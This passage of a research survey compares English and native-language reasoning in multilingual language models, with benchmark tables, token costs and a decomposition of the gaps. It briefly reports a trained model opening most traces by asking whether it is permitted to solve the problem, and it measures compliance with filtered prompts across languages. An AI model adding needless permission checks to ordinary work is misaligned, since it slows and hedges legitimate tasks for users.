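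These results support native-language prompts more than native-language steps, since the prompts didn't ask for steps. The English route also required two machine translations, and the judge may have marked down awkward phrasing in the second. Someone who can read an English answer wouldn't need that second translation.

Liu and colleagues also tested two models that are strong in both Chinese and English, Qwen1.5-72B and Yi-34B, on exam questions written in the test language rather than translated into it. They concluded that native-language prompts work better for models that are not centred on English. English is therefore a good default only for models trained mostly on English, and a worse one for Chinese questions asked of models from Chinese developers.

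Reasoning in English can also introduce mistakes. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, examined the wrong answers that the reasoning model QwQ-32B gave on MGSM when reasoning in English. GPT-4o-mini attributed 77% of the wrong answers in low-resource languages, and 30% in high-resource languages, to translation errors. Some of these errors may instead have come from faulty questions in MGSM. English reasoning was still more accurate overall, so reasoning in the question's language must have caused more errors than it avoided.

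### Steps that the user can read

Saji and colleagues argue that reasoning in the question's language lets users follow a model's thinking, but they did not test this with users. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani, in *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, make a similar case for schools, where a teacher could turn written steps into hints or worked examples.

Researchers tested Qwen3-32B on GSM8K in English, German, French and Luxembourgish. In Luxembourgish, accuracy was 33.5% when the prompt asked only for an answer and 51.5% when it asked for steps and the researchers took a majority vote of five solutions. The equivalent English scores were 78.1% and 87.5%. Without the vote, asking for steps would probably have raised accuracy less. For a single solution with steps, the model took about 7.6 seconds per problem in Luxembourgish and 5.7 in English.

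Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani did not test the steps with pupils. At 51.5% accuracy, the model would give a Luxembourgish pupil wrong answers to about half of the problems, and clear but mistaken steps could mislead the pupil. The case for native-language steps is stronger for better models, such as the two in *MGSM-Pro* that lost little accuracy by writing them.

### Better understanding or a different way of reasoning?

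Prompts that use several languages might help because restating a question makes it clearer, or because a model reasons differently in each language, so that French steps succeed where English ones fail. In *Disentangling Language Understanding and Reasoning Structures in Cross-lingual Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence inside two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

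Tran and colleagues first fed the models Wikipedia articles and picked out neurons, the small units that make up a model, that were active mainly for one language. Most of these neurons were in layers where the model's internal state already corresponded mostly to English words, even when the question was in another language. They took this to mean that the model had finished processing the question by then and that these neurons were used for reasoning.

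Next they prompted the models to play a group of experts who each solve the problem in their own language and compare their work. They switched off the neurons for one language at a time and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score how logically sound each expert's steps were. Soundness fell by an average of 8.3% in the language whose neurons were off, and by 1.6% in the others.

The largest drop was in Japanese with the smaller model, where soundness fell by 27.4% and accuracy on MGSM fell from 46.8% to 39.2%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. In the larger model, accuracy on MGSM fell by no more than 2.5 points in any language.

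The experiment shows that the models use partly separate machinery for each language. It does not show that this machinery reasons in a usefully different way, because the result would be the same if the neurons were needed only to write good Japanese. Tran and colleagues also did not test any very low-resource languages. The gains from restating a question are more direct evidence of better understanding. The Telugu results also support this, since an outside translation helped most there.

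### Sampling answers in several languages

If a model answers differently in different languages, asking the same question in several languages should produce a correct answer more often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, tested this on MGSM and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in 17 languages, including English, using human translations.

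They measured the best case, the share of questions for which at least one of the model's answers was correct. With 17 languages, this share reached about 90% on GPQA, around eight points higher than with 17 attempts at the English question. A single answer was right about 45% of the time. The table shows GPQA percentages for four answers at a time, averaged over random choices.

| Model | Average single answer, four languages | Majority vote, four languages | Majority vote, four English attempts | Best case, four languages | Best case, four English attempts |
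|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.5 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 70.0 | 65.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 36.9 | 48.8 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 66.4 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-70B | 49.0 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 75.5 | 74.3 |

The best case scored 15 to 21 points higher than the multilingual vote. The vote did no better than four attempts in English, so a user who can only take the most common answer gains nothing by adding languages.

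The best-case score is also a poor measure of ability on a multiple-choice test. GPQA questions have four options, so at least one of four random guesses is right 68% of the time, and at least one of 17 is right 99% of the time. Answers that vary more will raise the best case even if none reflects better reasoning. MGSM answers are numbers, which are hard to guess, but the best case there could only rise from about 90% to nearly 100%.

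Gao and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing an answer. When a prompt let the models pick their own language, either from a list or freely, Qwen chose English more than 99% of the time, so its answers lost their variety. When the models judged their own answers, they favoured particular languages whether or not the answer was right. LLaMA 3.1 picked the French answer 41.9% of the time when it was correct and 38.2% when it was wrong. For Swahili, the figures were 10.8% and 15.0%.

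AutoCAP, which prompts a model to choose which other languages to reason through, has also done badly with a small model. In *AdaMCoT*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own trained method and found that it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a truthfulness test in 30 of 32 languages, by up to nine points.

These results are less encouraging than the six-point gain from voting that Qin and colleagues reported. Their model was older and often misread the maths problems, so restating a question in several languages could correct more errors.

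### Prompting for verification and backtracking

Saji and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B's reasoning in English and in other languages. They used GPT-4o-mini to count four behaviors in the model's MGSM traces: setting sub-goals, verifying results, backtracking from a failed approach, and working backwards from the goal. All four were more common in the English traces, which also led to more correct answers. The behaviors may not have caused the difference in accuracy, since a model that is weaker in a language may both check less and make more mistakes.

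In the thesis *Beyond the Best Prompt*, Mistry (2026) tested whether describing these habits in the prompt narrows the gap, comparing seven combinations of instruction language, reasoning language and descriptions of the habits on two models and three languages. Structuring the reasoning in English was the best single strategy for both models, and it closed the gap between Hindi and English for a Qwen model. Whether the descriptions improved on an ordinary step-by-step prompt depended on the model.

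Mistry also measured the share of questions that at least one strategy solved. For the weaker model, this share was up to 20 to 25 points higher than the best single strategy's score, and only native reasoning solved some of those questions. Like the score that Gao and colleagues used, this is a best case that a user could reach only with a reliable way of picking the right answer.

This undergraduate honours thesis covers very few models and languages. It is a reasonable basis for trying such a prompt, but it is too limited to show whether prompting for verification helps in general.

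### Choosing a prompt today

With a leading model and a well-resourced language such as French or Japanese, the simplest choice is to write the prompt in that language and ask for steps in whichever language the reader prefers. A special template is unlikely to help much, because these models now write useful steps with little prompting.

With a leading model and a language such as Yoruba or Twi, it makes sense to ask the model to restate the question in English, solve it in English and then explain the solution in the user's language. A bilingual user can also check the restatement for misreadings. Keeping the original question in the prompt is safer than replacing it with a translation, especially if the question involves local customs or wordplay.

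If a small open model reads the language badly, a good external translation of the question will probably help more than any instruction, as it did for Llama 2. Having the model translate the question itself is worth trying only in languages it already handles fairly well. Chinese questions are better left in Chinese if the model was trained largely on Chinese text.

For summaries, paraphrases and other tasks without calculation, a short instruction with no steps or restatement often works better. With reasoning models, an instruction about which language to use may change only the language of the final response.

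No prompt works best across languages. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) describes XLT and voting across languages as partial solutions and finds no general framework for writing system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that work well in every language. Changing one word of XLT moved a score by more than four points, so anyone who depends on a prompt should compare a few versions on their own questions in each language they need.

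## What happens when a reasoning model must think in the user's language?

Open reasoning models mostly think in English, whatever language the question is in. A researcher can make them think in another language by starting the trace in that language, but accuracy then usually falls. The loss is small on school arithmetic in French or Chinese and very large on competition problems, especially in Telugu and Swahili. Traces in those two languages also use several times as many tokens as English traces and more often end without an answer.

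### The language a model uses by default

Qwen2.5 models answer a maths question in the language of the question, even when the prompt contains eight exemplars with English steps. Further training on a thousand English examples, which produced s1, can change this. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* found that on MGSM questions in Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese, at least 92.5% of the sentences in s1's reasoning traces were entirely in English.

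Most of the remaining sentences followed a pattern that the researchers call quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question and works out its meaning in English. In the Japanese version of the problem about a robe, s1 quoted the phrase about white fibre and checked that "half" referred to the amount of blue. It also noted that a slightly different Japanese phrase would have changed the answer. An English trace can therefore involve close reading of the original question.

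*Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found the same default in larger models. QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B consistently reasoned in English and then replied in the user's language, so the trace and the answer were in different languages in over 90% of cases. Across all the models tested, Swahili and Telugu questions led to English traces, while Japanese and Korean questions sometimes led to traces in the question's language or in Chinese.

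Telling a reasoning model in the prompt to think in a particular language often fails. Qi and colleagues tried this with the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1, one of the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. When they gave it French AIME questions and told it to think in French, 97% of the trace text was in English. When they did the same in Japanese, the language detector classed 80% of the text as Chinese and 9% as Japanese. The model did follow instructions to think in Russian. Even the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, reasoned in English when told to think in French.

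### Writing the first words of the trace

A more reliable method is to write the start of the trace for the model. If a researcher places a Thai sentence directly after the marker that opens the trace, the model is much more likely to continue in Thai.

Qi and colleagues opened the reasoning trace with a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in Thai", changing the language name as needed. Tam and colleagues used much shorter openings, such as the Spanish "Primero" (first), which they picked because models often began their own Spanish traces with it.

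The table shows how the opening sentence affected six models in the experiment by Qi and colleagues. In each pair of percentages, the first is the result with an instruction alone and the second is the result with the instruction plus the opening sentence. Skywork-OR1 is another family of open reasoning models.

| Model | AIME traces in the requested language | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
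|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| Distilled R1, 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
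| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

For the largest distilled R1, the share of AIME traces in the requested language rose from 46% to 98%, and accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On the much easier MGSM problems, its accuracy did not fall, but the other five models lost between 1.6 and 6.8 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues conclude that the loss shrinks as models grow. On AIME, the two 32B models did lose a smaller share of their correct answers, about a third, compared with between 44% and 52% for the smaller models. But the larger Skywork model had the largest loss in points, 15.2.

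These figures don't measure the native reasoning gap. The averages appear to cover all 121 pairings of a question language with a trace language, including odd ones such as a German question with a Telugu trace. The baseline is also whatever trace the model wrote when asked to use a given language, and for the distilled R1 models that trace was already in the requested language nearly half the time.

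### Losses by language

Tam and colleagues measured the native reasoning gap by running each question twice, once with an English opening and once with an opening in the question's language. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which they translated with Google Translate. The table shows percentage accuracy, first with English traces and then with native ones.

| Question language | Distilled R1, 8B (built on Llama) | Qwen3-30B | QwQ-32B |
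|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.8 → 73.6 | 91.4 → 89.4 | 92.4 → 90.6 |
| Russian | 78.4 → 59.4 | 90.6 → 90.0 | 91.2 → 90.6 |
| Korean | 69.8 → 41.6 | 89.8 → 88.0 | 90.6 → 88.2 |
| Spanish | 80.2 → 46.8 | 91.0 → 83.8 | 92.2 → 93.2 |
| Japanese | 74.6 → 32.6 | 89.4 → 81.8 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| Telugu | 42.2 → 16.8 | 87.0 → 68.4 | 84.4 → 65.2 |
| Swahili | 37.0 → 3.8 | 72.4 → 29.6 | 67.8 → 55.6 |

QwQ-32B lost less than three points in the five better-resourced languages, and nothing in Spanish, but it lost 19.2 points in Telugu and 12.2 in Swahili. Qwen3-30B, a model of similar overall strength, lost 42.8 points in Swahili, so a good result for one model in one language is weak evidence of how another model will perform.

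The smallest model lost 33.4 points in Spanish but only 5.2 in Chinese, a pattern that the size of the training text does not explain. Its training traces were in English and Chinese, and its tendency to verify its steps seems to have carried over poorly to some other languages, which may explain the gap. When Tam and colleagues gave it English problems and started its reasoning trace in different languages, the average trace contained 7.3 verification steps in English, 8.5 in Chinese, 0.3 in Spanish, and just over one each in Telugu and Swahili. A language model labelled the steps, so the exact counts are less reliable than the contrast between languages.

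Banning tokens from other languages is another way to control the language of the trace. Tam and colleagues tried this with the same small model and report no significant difference between the ban and an opening phrase. In Japanese, though, accuracy was 42.0% with the ban and 32.6% with the opening phrase. The ban produced fewer Japanese traces, 64% against 75%, which may explain the higher accuracy.

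Losses are much smaller on school arithmetic. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* forced s1 to reason in the language of MGSM questions by translating the system prompt, the opening and the "Wait" added at the end of the trace to make the model continue. The baseline used the same three devices in English, so they cannot account for the losses. The 32B model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.5% on high-resource languages (a group that includes English) and from 80.8% to 73.4% on Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The 7B model's accuracy fell by 2.4 and 9.2 points on the same two groups.

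One gentler method avoided the loss of accuracy by letting s1 finish its English trace and then adding "Wait" in the user's language. The 32B model scored 81.7% on the four low-resource languages, slightly above the baseline, because it kept reasoning in English. Only 0.2% of its trace was in the user's language.

The researchers also ran the 14B model on every pairing of question language and trace language. Averaged over the 11 question languages, accuracy was 84.4% with English traces, 83.7% with French, 82.2% with Chinese, 80.7% with Thai, 71.5% with Telugu and 67.3% with Swahili. The model's extra training contained no French traces, so the reasoning skill it learned in English carried over almost fully to French, at least for problems at this level.

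### Do larger models close the gap?

On hard problems, increasing model size has helped reasoning in the user's language much less than reasoning in English. Barua and colleagues tested four distilled R1 models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5 and trained on the same 800,000 traces. The rest of their training was nearly identical, so differences between them mostly reflect size.

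The test used the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in English and nine other languages, with five attempts at each. When reasoning in English, larger models scored nearly as well on questions in Chinese, French, Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai and Latvian as on questions in English. Scores on Marathi, Telugu and Swahili questions still lagged at 32 billion parameters.

At 32B, native traces lowered accuracy by an average of 28.8 points compared with English traces. In all nine languages, the 32B model with native traces failed to beat the 7B model working entirely in English. Accuracy in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed near zero at every model size.

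Barua and colleagues confirmed the gap with two larger models built on Llama 3.3. The table shows AIME accuracy in per cent, first with English traces and then with native-language ones.

| Question language | Nemotron Super, 49B | Distilled R1, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 70.7 → 41.0 | 58.0 → 39.7 |
| French | 69.7 → 47.3 | 58.7 → 41.7 |
| Japanese | 68.7 → 28.0 | 55.0 → 6.0 |
| Thai | 66.0 → 20.3 | 51.0 → 21.3 |
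| Telugu | 56.7 → 9.3 | 45.3 → 17.3 |
| Swahili | 65.7 → 12.0 | 55.3 → 25.3 |
| Average of nine languages | 65.5 → 24.7 | 52.6 → 24.2 |

The scoring partly explains the 6.0% in Japanese. Barua and colleagues marked an answer wrong if less than 90% of the response was in the requested language, and only a quarter of the 70B model's Japanese responses met that threshold, because the model often switched to Chinese. They found that most answers after such a switch were wrong anyway. The 32B model met the threshold at least 95% of the time in every language, so the language rule explains little of its 28.8-point loss.

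That loss is more than three times the 8.5 points that Qi and colleagues found for the same model on problems from the same two years, probably mostly because the studies were designed differently. Qi and colleagues included English and Chinese traces in their average, which lowered the model's score little or not at all, and compared forced traces with traces in a mixture of languages. Barua and colleagues compared native traces with English ones for the same non-English questions, so their figure is closer to what a Thai or Swahili speaker would lose.

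Neither study measured the gap in the much larger closed models that most people use. *MGSM-Pro* found small losses when Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 wrote their reasoning steps in the problem's language, but it tested them on school math problems and without long reasoning traces.

### Longer chains, larger losses

The gap between English and native-language reasoning seems to grow with the length of the reasoning. Barua and colleagues compared AIME with MMLU-ProX, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. When the 32B distilled R1 reasoned in English, it wrote an average of 11,300 tokens per AIME problem and 2,900 per MMLU-ProX question. On MMLU-ProX, native-language reasoning was competitive with English reasoning in the high- and middle-resource languages, and beat it in Chinese and French.

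Length could produce this pattern because small differences in accuracy per step compound. If a model completes each step without a fatal mistake 99.5% of the time in English and 99% of the time in another language, then after 10 steps it is still on track in 95% of cases in English and 90% in the other language. After 100 steps, the figures are 61% and 37%, so the gap has grown from 5 points to 24. Real models can catch and repair mistakes, which should soften the effect, but the Spanish traces described above suggest that some models check less in other languages.

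Other experiments found the same pattern. The largest distilled R1 lost accuracy on AIME and GPQA but not on MGSM. Saji and colleagues translated the 198 hardest GPQA science questions into Danish and five Indian languages and found a much larger native reasoning gap for Qwen3-32B than on MGSM. Danish was the exception, with a smaller gap than the Indian languages.

These results don't isolate the effect of chain length, because the tests that need long traces are also harder and cover different subjects. AIME is all maths, while MMLU-ProX includes many questions that depend on recall. Barua and colleagues call chain length the most natural interpretation, which is fair, but testing this firmly would require problems of equal difficulty that differ only in the number of steps.

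### How native traces go wrong

Barua and colleagues also examined why answers were wrong. For each way of reasoning, they sampled 100 incorrect AIME responses per language from the 70B distilled R1, leaving out responses in the wrong language. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the most serious error in each response. Native speakers checked 20 responses in each of four languages and largely agreed with its choices.

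| Most serious error | English traces, share of wrong answers | Native traces, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning step | 47.6% | 34.4% |
| Missing or misused concept | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Output failure | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Misread problem or calculation slip | 30.3% | 29.4% |

An output failure means the model gave no usable answer, for example because it left out the required box or repeated one sentence endlessly. These failures were almost absent from English traces. In Telugu, the share of conceptual errors also rose from 14% with English traces to 28% with Telugu ones.

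The table gives each error type as a share of wrong answers, and native traces produced many more wrong answers than English ones, so the smaller share for faulty reasoning in native traces doesn't mean it happened less often. Based on the average accuracy and allowing for responses in the wrong language, faulty reasoning was about as common with both, spoiling roughly 23% of all attempts with English traces and 25% with native ones. Native traces also had more conceptual errors, which rose from about 10% to 18% of attempts, and more output failures, which rose from almost none to 8%.

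Misreadings are part of the last row, but whether the gap between languages comes mainly from comprehension failures is a separate question.

### What native traces cost in tokens

The table shows the average length of a response from the 32B distilled R1, in thousands of tokens, as Barua and colleagues measured it.

| Question language | AIME, English trace | AIME, native trace | MMLU-ProX, English trace | MMLU-ProX, native trace |
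|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 11.0 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | 11.0 | 15.7 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Japanese | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Thai | 11.1 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Swahili | 11.7 | 23.0 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
| Marathi | 11.1 | 28.3 | 2.9 | 17.3 |
| Telugu | 10.7 | 31.1 | 3.0 | 26.7 |

Reasoning traces in English were about the same length whatever the language of the question. Telugu traces were nearly three times as long as English ones on AIME and almost nine times as long on MMLU-ProX.

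Telugu responses on AIME averaged 31,100 tokens, close to the 32,768-token limit at which Barua and colleagues stopped every response. Most must have reached the limit or come near it, and a response that is cut off usually contains no final answer. The limit may therefore explain part of the near-zero score in Telugu. Raising it would help only if the model was still making progress and not repeating itself.

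In French, by contrast, native traces were shorter than English ones on both tests. This did not reduce accuracy on MMLU-ProX, but French traces lowered the model's accuracy on AIME, where trying several approaches matters more. When traces are short in a language with plenty of training text, the model may have switched to writing an ordinary worked solution, without the checks and fresh starts it learned in English.

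The tokenizer causes much of the extra length in other languages. Barua and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models and found that accuracy was much lower in languages with longer responses. The correlation was -0.82 for a model trained on English traces, but it shrank to -0.16 when they measured length in bytes instead of tokens. They conclude that the models needed more tokens to write the same amount in low-resource languages, and were not thinking for longer.

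Models also need extra computation on school math problems. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* found that Swahili traces on MGSM took about 3.5 times as much computation as French ones. Since providers generally charge by the token, a Swahili speaker who wanted a readable trace would pay several times as much for an answer that is more likely to be wrong.

### A model that always thinks in Japanese

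A developer can train a model to reason in the user's language instead of forcing it to with each question. Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter model at CyberAgent, a Japanese internet company. Jinnai started with Qwen-3-Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B already trained on a large amount of extra Japanese text.

Jinnai first trained the model briefly on reasoning traces that another model had translated into Japanese. Jinnai then used reinforcement learning, with partial rewards for using the right format, reasoning in Japanese and answering correctly. A later stage rewarded only correct answers in the exact format. The finished model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark question, including those in English.

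The extra Japanese text was necessary. Jinnai gave ordinary Qwen3-8B the same start and the same rewards, and after 15,000 training steps only 6 of 192 traces contained any Japanese. The Swallow version switched completely to Japanese in a few hundred steps. Rewards can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and ordinary Qwen3-8B almost never reasoned in Japanese unless instructed to.

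Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana, a Japanese script. By this test, the two comparison models reasoned in Japanese between 33% and 73% of the time on Japanese questions, but the true rates may be lower because an English trace that quotes a Japanese phrase would pass. Sample traces from CAT-Thinking were fully in Japanese.

CAT-Thinking at best matched the English-reasoning models on maths, science and coding. It was competitive on most English tests but fell behind on the Japanese versions of GPQA and PolyMath, a drawback for a model meant for Japanese users. Jinnai suspects it fell behind because most of the training tasks were in English, even though the traces were in Japanese.

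The comparison may also favour CAT-Thinking. Jinnai limited responses to 4,096 tokens and penalised CAT-Thinking in training for exceeding that limit, so it learned to be brief. On one biology question, its trace had 1,646 characters, compared with 11,963 for Qwen3. Qwen3 had no such training, and on hard problems the limit probably cut off many of its traces. With a higher limit, the English-reasoning models might have had a larger lead. Because CAT-Thinking was trained to be brief, the study also gives little evidence of how many tokens reasoning in Japanese normally takes.

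Training led CAT-Thinking to begin 84.8% of its traces with a stock question about whether it was permitted to solve this type of problem. The question appeared on every AIME problem but on only 31% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test. Jinnai attributes this habit to an early reward that required at least ten tokens of reasoning, a length the question easily reached. A Japanese reader can understand the question, but it doesn't explain how the model solved the problem.

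### Culture, safety and moral judgement

There is only weak evidence that reasoning in the native language helps with questions that depend on local knowledge or values. Tam and colleagues tested reasoning in each country's main language on CulturalBench, which asks about customs around the world. Average scores rose by 1.0 point in Southern Europe and 2.9 in Oceania. The gain in Oceania is hard to attribute to native-language reasoning, because English is the main language of the region's largest countries.

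CAT-Thinking did worse than the Swallow model it came from on all three of Jinnai's tests of Japanese morality and cultural bias. It scored 86.7% against 88.3% on everyday moral judgements from Japan, and 85.8% against 97.9% on a cultural-bias test called Jubaku. It also did worse on moral questions translated from English, so the cause is more likely a general loss from training so heavily on maths and code than the change of reasoning language alone.

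The results on safety are mixed too. Tam and colleagues translated 2,000 prompts that had triggered a content filter and counted how often models complied. Forcing QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B to reason in English raised the compliance rate by 1 to 3.5 percentage points in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish. On average across all four models, however, the trace language changed the rate by at most one point in every language except Russian, where models complied with 16.1% of prompts when reasoning in Russian and 11.5% when reasoning in English.

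Moral dilemmas show the drawbacks more clearly. *MET* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026) tests models on long dilemmas in six languages, with details adapted to each culture instead of translated directly. Each dilemma includes a character description, and the model decides whether that character would accept a given action. The description determines whether the right answer is yes, no or ambiguous. The score is macro F1, which balances missed and mistaken answers for each option and then averages the results.

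Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the dilemmas with and without an opening phrase in the user's language. The table shows the results in per cent, first without the phrase and then with it.

| Language | Reasoning in that language | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 16.7 → 88.4 | 65.7 → 64.1 |
| Hindi | 21.0 → 99.3 | 52.3 → 45.7 |
| Korean | 12.8 → 99.2 | 56.7 → 51.2 |
| Malay | 16.0 → 89.4 | 62.5 → 63.4 |
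| Chinese | 86.8 → 84.9 | 55.9 → 57.7 |
| Average | 30.7 → 92.2 | 58.6 → 56.4 |

The average loss was 2.2 points, but the change varied widely by language. Hindi lost 6.6 points and Korean 5.4, while Malay and Chinese gained slightly. With about 1,400 questions in Hindi and 1,600 in Korean, sampling error is unlikely to explain those losses. The model already reasoned in Chinese without the phrase and did so no more often with it, so the Chinese result does not test the effect of switching to native reasoning.

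The average loss was 3.2 points across the four languages in which the phrase changed the trace. This is small next to the losses on AIME, even though Qwen3-4B is much smaller than the models Barua and colleagues tested. It suggests that switching languages harms reasoning about a dilemma less than it harms a long mathematical derivation. The loss still matters for Hindi speakers, because the model's scores in Hindi were already the lowest without the phrase.

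## Does the gap come from misreading the question or from weak reasoning?

When a reasoning model writes its trace in English, it loses accuracy on Swahili questions mostly because it misreads them. Putting a correct English translation at the start of the trace closes most of the gap. A model that also has to reason in Swahili loses additional accuracy, which this kind of experiment cannot detect.

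### Three stages and two repairs

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divide answering a Swahili maths problem into three stages. The model works out what the question means, usually by translating it into English early in its trace, then reasons in English and writes a response in Swahili. A failure at any stage can lead to a wrong answer, so they tried to repair each stage separately and measured how much accuracy each repair restored.

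To correct any misreading of the question, they wrote the start of the model's reasoning trace. The trace begins "I understand the question as", followed by the test's own English version of the question, and the model continues from there. The Swahili question stays in the prompt.

To correct for errors in writing the final response, they took the answer from the reasoning trace instead. A model that reaches the right number in its trace but misstates it in Swahili still gets credit.

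They had no direct way to repair reasoning. They attributed to it whatever part of the gap the other two repairs left unexplained.

Four accuracies go into the calculation. S₀ is accuracy with no repair, S_U with the translation supplied, S_T with the answer taken from the trace, and S_UT with both. S_max is accuracy in the model's best language, usually English. The gap is H = S_max − S₀, and the formulas divide it as follows:

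Understanding: φ_U = ½ [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

Generation: φ_T = ½ [(S_T − S₀) + (S_UT − S_U)]

Reasoning: φ_R = H − φ_U − φ_T

If φ_U or φ_T comes out negative, Kang and colleagues set it to zero.

Each of the first two formulas averages the effect of a repair made on its own and its effect when made after the other repair. This is a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors when the order of their contributions matters. The order matters a good deal for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study. Taking the answer from the trace raised its Swahili accuracy by only 1.1 points on its own, but by 11.8 points when the model was also given the translation, because the trace seldom contains the right answer if the model has misread the question.

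### The calculation for Swahili

Qwen3-4B solved 96.5% of the English problems at PolyMath's easiest level and 29.3% of the Swahili ones, a gap of 67.2 points. Its Swahili score rose to 88.0% with a translation of each problem supplied, to 31.7% with the answer taken from its reasoning trace, and to 90.1% with both changes.

Understanding: ½ [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55

Generation: ½ [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25

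Reasoning: 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Misreading therefore accounts for about 87% of the Swahili gap. The opening sentence does not help by itself. On English questions, where it only repeats the problem, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 95.2%.

The method may slightly overstate how much the model misreads. The supplied translation is usually the English original that translators turned into Swahili, so it also restores any detail they lost, and the method would count that loss as the model's misreading. However, Kang and colleagues also tried translations by GPT-4.1, which had only the Swahili text to work from, and Qwen3-4B still reached 85.3%. Faulty Swahili questions therefore can't explain much of the 58.55 points.

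### Other languages and larger models

The split looks different in languages that the model reads well. The next table applies the formulas to the published accuracies of Qwen3-4B on the same problems. The first two columns are percentages and the rest are percentage points.

| Language | Accuracy | With translation supplied | Gap | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
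| Swahili | 29.3 | 88.0 | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 87.7 | 26.6 | 18.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 94.4 | 13.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Japanese | 85.3 | 91.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| German | 88.0 | 89.6 | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

In German, more than three quarters of the small gap is attributed to reasoning, which is hard to believe of a model that reads German well and reasons in English. The reasoning share is whatever misreading doesn't explain, so it also includes random variation and errors in the test. PolyMath's easiest level comes from MGSM, whose German version contains several questions that differ from the English. A model that sees a German question and a conflicting English translation may follow the German and be marked wrong.

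Kang and colleagues' average across languages gives more weight to languages with larger gaps. Swahili alone makes up more than two fifths of the total gap at this level, so their conclusion that misunderstanding the question accounts for most of the gap applies mainly to languages the model reads badly.

The next table shows the same calculation for Swahili with four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

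| Model | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | With translation supplied | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 | 65.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 | 32.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 6.9 |

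English accuracy barely changed as model size increased from 4 to 14 billion parameters, while Swahili accuracy rose by 44 points. Almost all of the Swahili improvement came from better comprehension of the questions. In gpt-oss-20b, which has the best Swahili comprehension, misunderstood questions account for only a little over half of the remaining gap.

Weak reasoning did not account for a larger share of the gap on harder problems. At PolyMath's second-hardest level, which Kang and colleagues call high, Qwen3-4B scored 28.8% in Swahili and 50.4% with the translation, against 53.9% in English. By the formulas, 21.5 of the 25.1 missing points come from understanding and 3.2 from reasoning. Losses from reasoning in the question's language, by contrast, seem to grow as the reasoning gets longer. The two results are compatible because Qwen3-4B does its long reasoning in English whichever language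 the question is in.

### What misreading looks like

One Korean problem asks how much shorter a candle gets between 1 pm and 5 pm if it loses 2 centimetres every hour. Qwen3-1.7B misread the candle as a matchstick and the rate as 2 centimetres per minute, so it multiplied 240 minutes by 2 and got 480 centimetres instead of 8. The arithmetic was correct. The model wrote in its trace that 480 seemed very large and that there might be a misunderstanding, but it did not reread the unit.

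Qwen3-4B produced a similar trace on a Swahili problem about oranges. It wrote "This is confusing" and then left out the condition that one orange was bad.

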